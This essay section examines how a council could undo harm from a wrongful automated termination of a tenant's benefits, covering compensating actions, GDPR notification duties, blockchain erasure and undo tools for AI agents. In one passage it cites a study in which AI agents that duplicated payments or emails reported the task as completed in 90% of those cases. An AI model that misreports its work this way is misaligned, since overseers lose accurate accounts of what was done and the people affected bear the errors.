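Correcting all ten copies would still leave the tenant worse off than on 2 March. The tenant has borrowed money to pay the landlord and owes £60 in interest. The landlord, having seen two months of arrears, has decided not to renew the lease in June. The benefits system records none of this, so an officer who checks only whether the record is correct will close the case.

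HMRC's experience shows how easily an institution can lose sight of this kind of harm. It offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people, about £63 each. HMRC points to the low total as a sign of how claimants fared. The total may also be low because few people knew they could ask or had the energy to do so. The National Audit Office found that HMRC couldn't say how long it took on average to restart a payment, so there is no good way to tell.

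### Offsetting one step at a time

When nobody can erase an effect, the institution can try to offset it with a compensating action, such as a refund or a reinstatement. In 1987, database researchers worked out a method for this called the saga pattern. It divides a long process into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If the process fails, the system carries out those actions in reverse order.

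The council ended the claim, cancelled the payments, wrote to the landlord, created a debt and passed it to a collector. To undo these steps in reverse order, it would recall the debt from the collector, cancel it, write to the landlord again, pay the £1,400 and reopen the claim. This order suits the tenant, because a collector who hasn't heard from the council might phone again while an officer is updating the file. But the council might pay the £1,400 first if the landlord is threatening eviction.

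The repair can also cause a new error. Suppose the council asks its bank to pay the £1,400 and gets no reply. If it asks again, the tenant may receive £2,800, and the council may then pursue them for a second debt they did nothing to cause.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine recent AI models handled missing confirmations in a simulation of services such as billing and email. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models usually checked before trying again, and repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the first request was still on its way, a check could not yet find it, and these models repeated the action in 56% of cases. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all cases where they had duplicated an action.

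A reference number that the receiving service accepts only once prevents duplicates. Better checking can't fully prevent them, because a delayed request and a lost one look the same until the delayed one arrives. When every service in the simulation accepted such numbers, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of cases, and the remaining ones came from agents that had left out the number or changed it. The council should therefore attach a reference number to every repair payment, whether a person or an AI sends it. Refunding the extra payment afterwards would be a poor substitute because, as Li points out, the double charge would still have happened.

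### Telling everyone who received the error

European law requires part of this repair. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, it must also name the recipients. Chapter III of the UK GDPR contains the same duty, so it applies to the council.

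The tenant can use the list of recipients to check the council's work. If the council names the landlord and the debt collector but forgets the fraud database, the tenant may discover the omission only when another agency turns them down. The council can't produce a complete list unless it recorded each disclosure at the time. For an agency that copies thousands of records to other offices every month, a log of disclosures is probably more useful than any undo function.

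Article 19 requires the council to pass on the correction, but doesn't say that a recipient must reconsider what it did with the wrong information. The debt collector could change "moved abroad" to "resident" and still expect its fee. The council would do better to instruct the collector to close the case and confirm that it has done so.

Records that nobody can alter conflict with the rights to correction and erasure. The conflict is sharpest on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose participants each keep a copy and can detect any change to an old entry. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, says in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that an organisation can't excuse itself by saying that deletion is technically impossible, because it chose the technology.

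The EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling the first can sometimes satisfy the right to correction, even though the first stays visible. In other cases the right may require erasure. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, criticises the guidelines for not explaining what this means in practice. A visible "moved abroad, later cancelled" record might be harmless in the council's own log but damaging in a ledger that landlords can read.

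The EDPB's main advice is to keep personal details off the blockchain. The organisation stores the tenant's file in an ordinary database and puts only a coded fingerprint of it, made with a secret key, on the chain. Anyone with the file and the key can check whether the file has been altered. If the organisation deletes both, the fingerprint should no longer identify anyone, but it also stops being useful as evidence. A council that erased the file too early would therefore destroy the tenant's proof that the termination was wrong. The council should keep the file at least until the time for appeals and compensation claims has passed. The EDPB recommends considering other tools where an institution doesn't need such strong protection against tampering.

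### What AI agents can take back

Research on undo for AI agents has also moved from restoring files to the harder problem of dealing with effects on other people. In *GoEX* (2024), Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check its code beforehand. Their system lets an agent act first and a person reverse the result. It uses version control for files and can hold a database change open until the user confirms it. For online services, it looks up an action that reverses the first or asks an AI model to suggest one.

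Patil and colleagues acknowledged that this does not work for a sent email. For such cases, they suggested limiting the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. They also accepted that checking the result isn't always best. Tasting a cake may tell you more than reading the recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to examine the process. A benefits decision is closer to the audit report, because a refusal letter can seem sound even when the decision is wrong.

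*POLAR* (2026) describes two later systems that plan the reversal more carefully. SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them. *POLAR* objects that people can audit these rollbacks only after they have run. In the council's case, an AI that believes the tenant has moved abroad also has no reason to start a rollback.

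The strongest test results come from software work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files and working context at every step, so the agent can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. In tests on 82 engineering assignments, two OpenAI models each completed more assignments this way than by carrying on from the mistake, starting again, or having another AI review each action in advance. With the stronger model, advance review did markedly worse than carrying on.

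The results from Zhuang and colleagues are good evidence that returning to an earlier state can work better than patching a mistake, at least when somebody points the mistake out. After each failed attempt in their test, the agent received a message identifying the first requirement it had missed. A benefits agent that misreads a letter gets no such message. Zhuang and colleagues also restore only the files in the agent's workspace, and say that network requests and calls to outside services cannot be undone.

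*ChronoMem* (2026) has the same limit. It saves a new version of an agent's entire long-term memory at every change and lets the user restore an earlier version by asking in ordinary language. The council could make its agent forget that the tenant had moved, but the landlord would still have the letter. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that an agent's own information can always be restored to an earlier state, but the outside world can be only partly restored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of outside effects in even fewer.

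### Who can start a reversal

The officer who approved the termination can reverse it fastest, and should be free to do so until the letters go out. After that, relying on the officer makes less sense, because they have already accepted the wrong summary and may not want to draw attention to the mistake.

An auditor can see that the same error affects many people. If the AI has mistaken 40 temporary trips for permanent moves, the council shouldn't wait for all 40 people to phone before it acts. Once HMRC understood its own problem, it similarly checked employment records for the suspended claims, and by mid-November 2025 it had automatically restarted 5,327 payments. But an auditor who decides individual cases will later have to audit their own decisions, so it would be better to let the auditor pause a group of terminations and send them to other officers to decide.

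The tenant knows they haven't moved. The council could let an objection from the tenant restart the payments immediately, while leaving the final decision to an officer who reads the original letter. Some people would use this to collect money they aren't entitled to. HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and believes this is why it found only 38% of the cases ineligible, compared with 54% in an earlier pilot. If HMRC is right, some of the claims it accepted were probably invalid. The council would limit such losses by making the restart provisional until an officer has seen the evidence.

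The affected person also needs to be able to contest a decision that a program has already carried out. Some blockchains run "smart contracts", programs that act automatically when set conditions are met. The EDPB says that where a decision made this way falls under Article 22, the person must be able to contest it even after the program has run, regardless of what the blockchain records.

### Does an undo button make reviewers careless?

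Officers may check a termination less carefully if they know that the council can reverse it. For Patil and colleagues, less checking beforehand was part of the purpose of undo. The effect is plausible, but there is little evidence of its size. The tests of undo for AI agents measured whether software could restore files, databases and memory, not whether people approve more errors when they can reverse an approval.

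In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff looked for signs of UK employment before suspending a payment. For the wider rollout, HMRC moved that check to the end of the process, after the suspension. It had assessed the burden on eligible claimants as small, which is consistent with the concern that institutions take less care when they expect to correct mistakes later. But HMRC says the main reason was that it had only temporary staff, who were too inexperienced to do the check. Moreover, the people designing the process made this decision, so it is only weak, indirect evidence of how reviewers behave.

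Even if the objection is right, a reversal that works would usually be worth having. In the council's earlier figures, an irreversible error cost £14,000 and a reversible one £2,000. If officers catch 70% of irreversible errors, the average loss is £4,200 per error. Making those errors reversible would cut the average loss to £2,000, even if officers stopped catching them.

An undo button is dangerous if it reverses less than officers think. Suppose it quickly corrects the council's own records but can't bring back a lost flat, and so reduces the loss only from £14,000 to £11,500. The council would then be worse off if the button made officers slightly less careful, so that they caught 63% of errors instead of 70%. Before ending the tenant's payments, an officer should therefore see which effects the council can reverse and which it can't once the letter to the landlord has gone out.

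The council could test the effect on its own officers by planting errors in the cases they review. It would tell a randomly chosen half that they can reverse a termination within two weeks and the other half that their approval is final, then compare how many of the planted errors each group catches.
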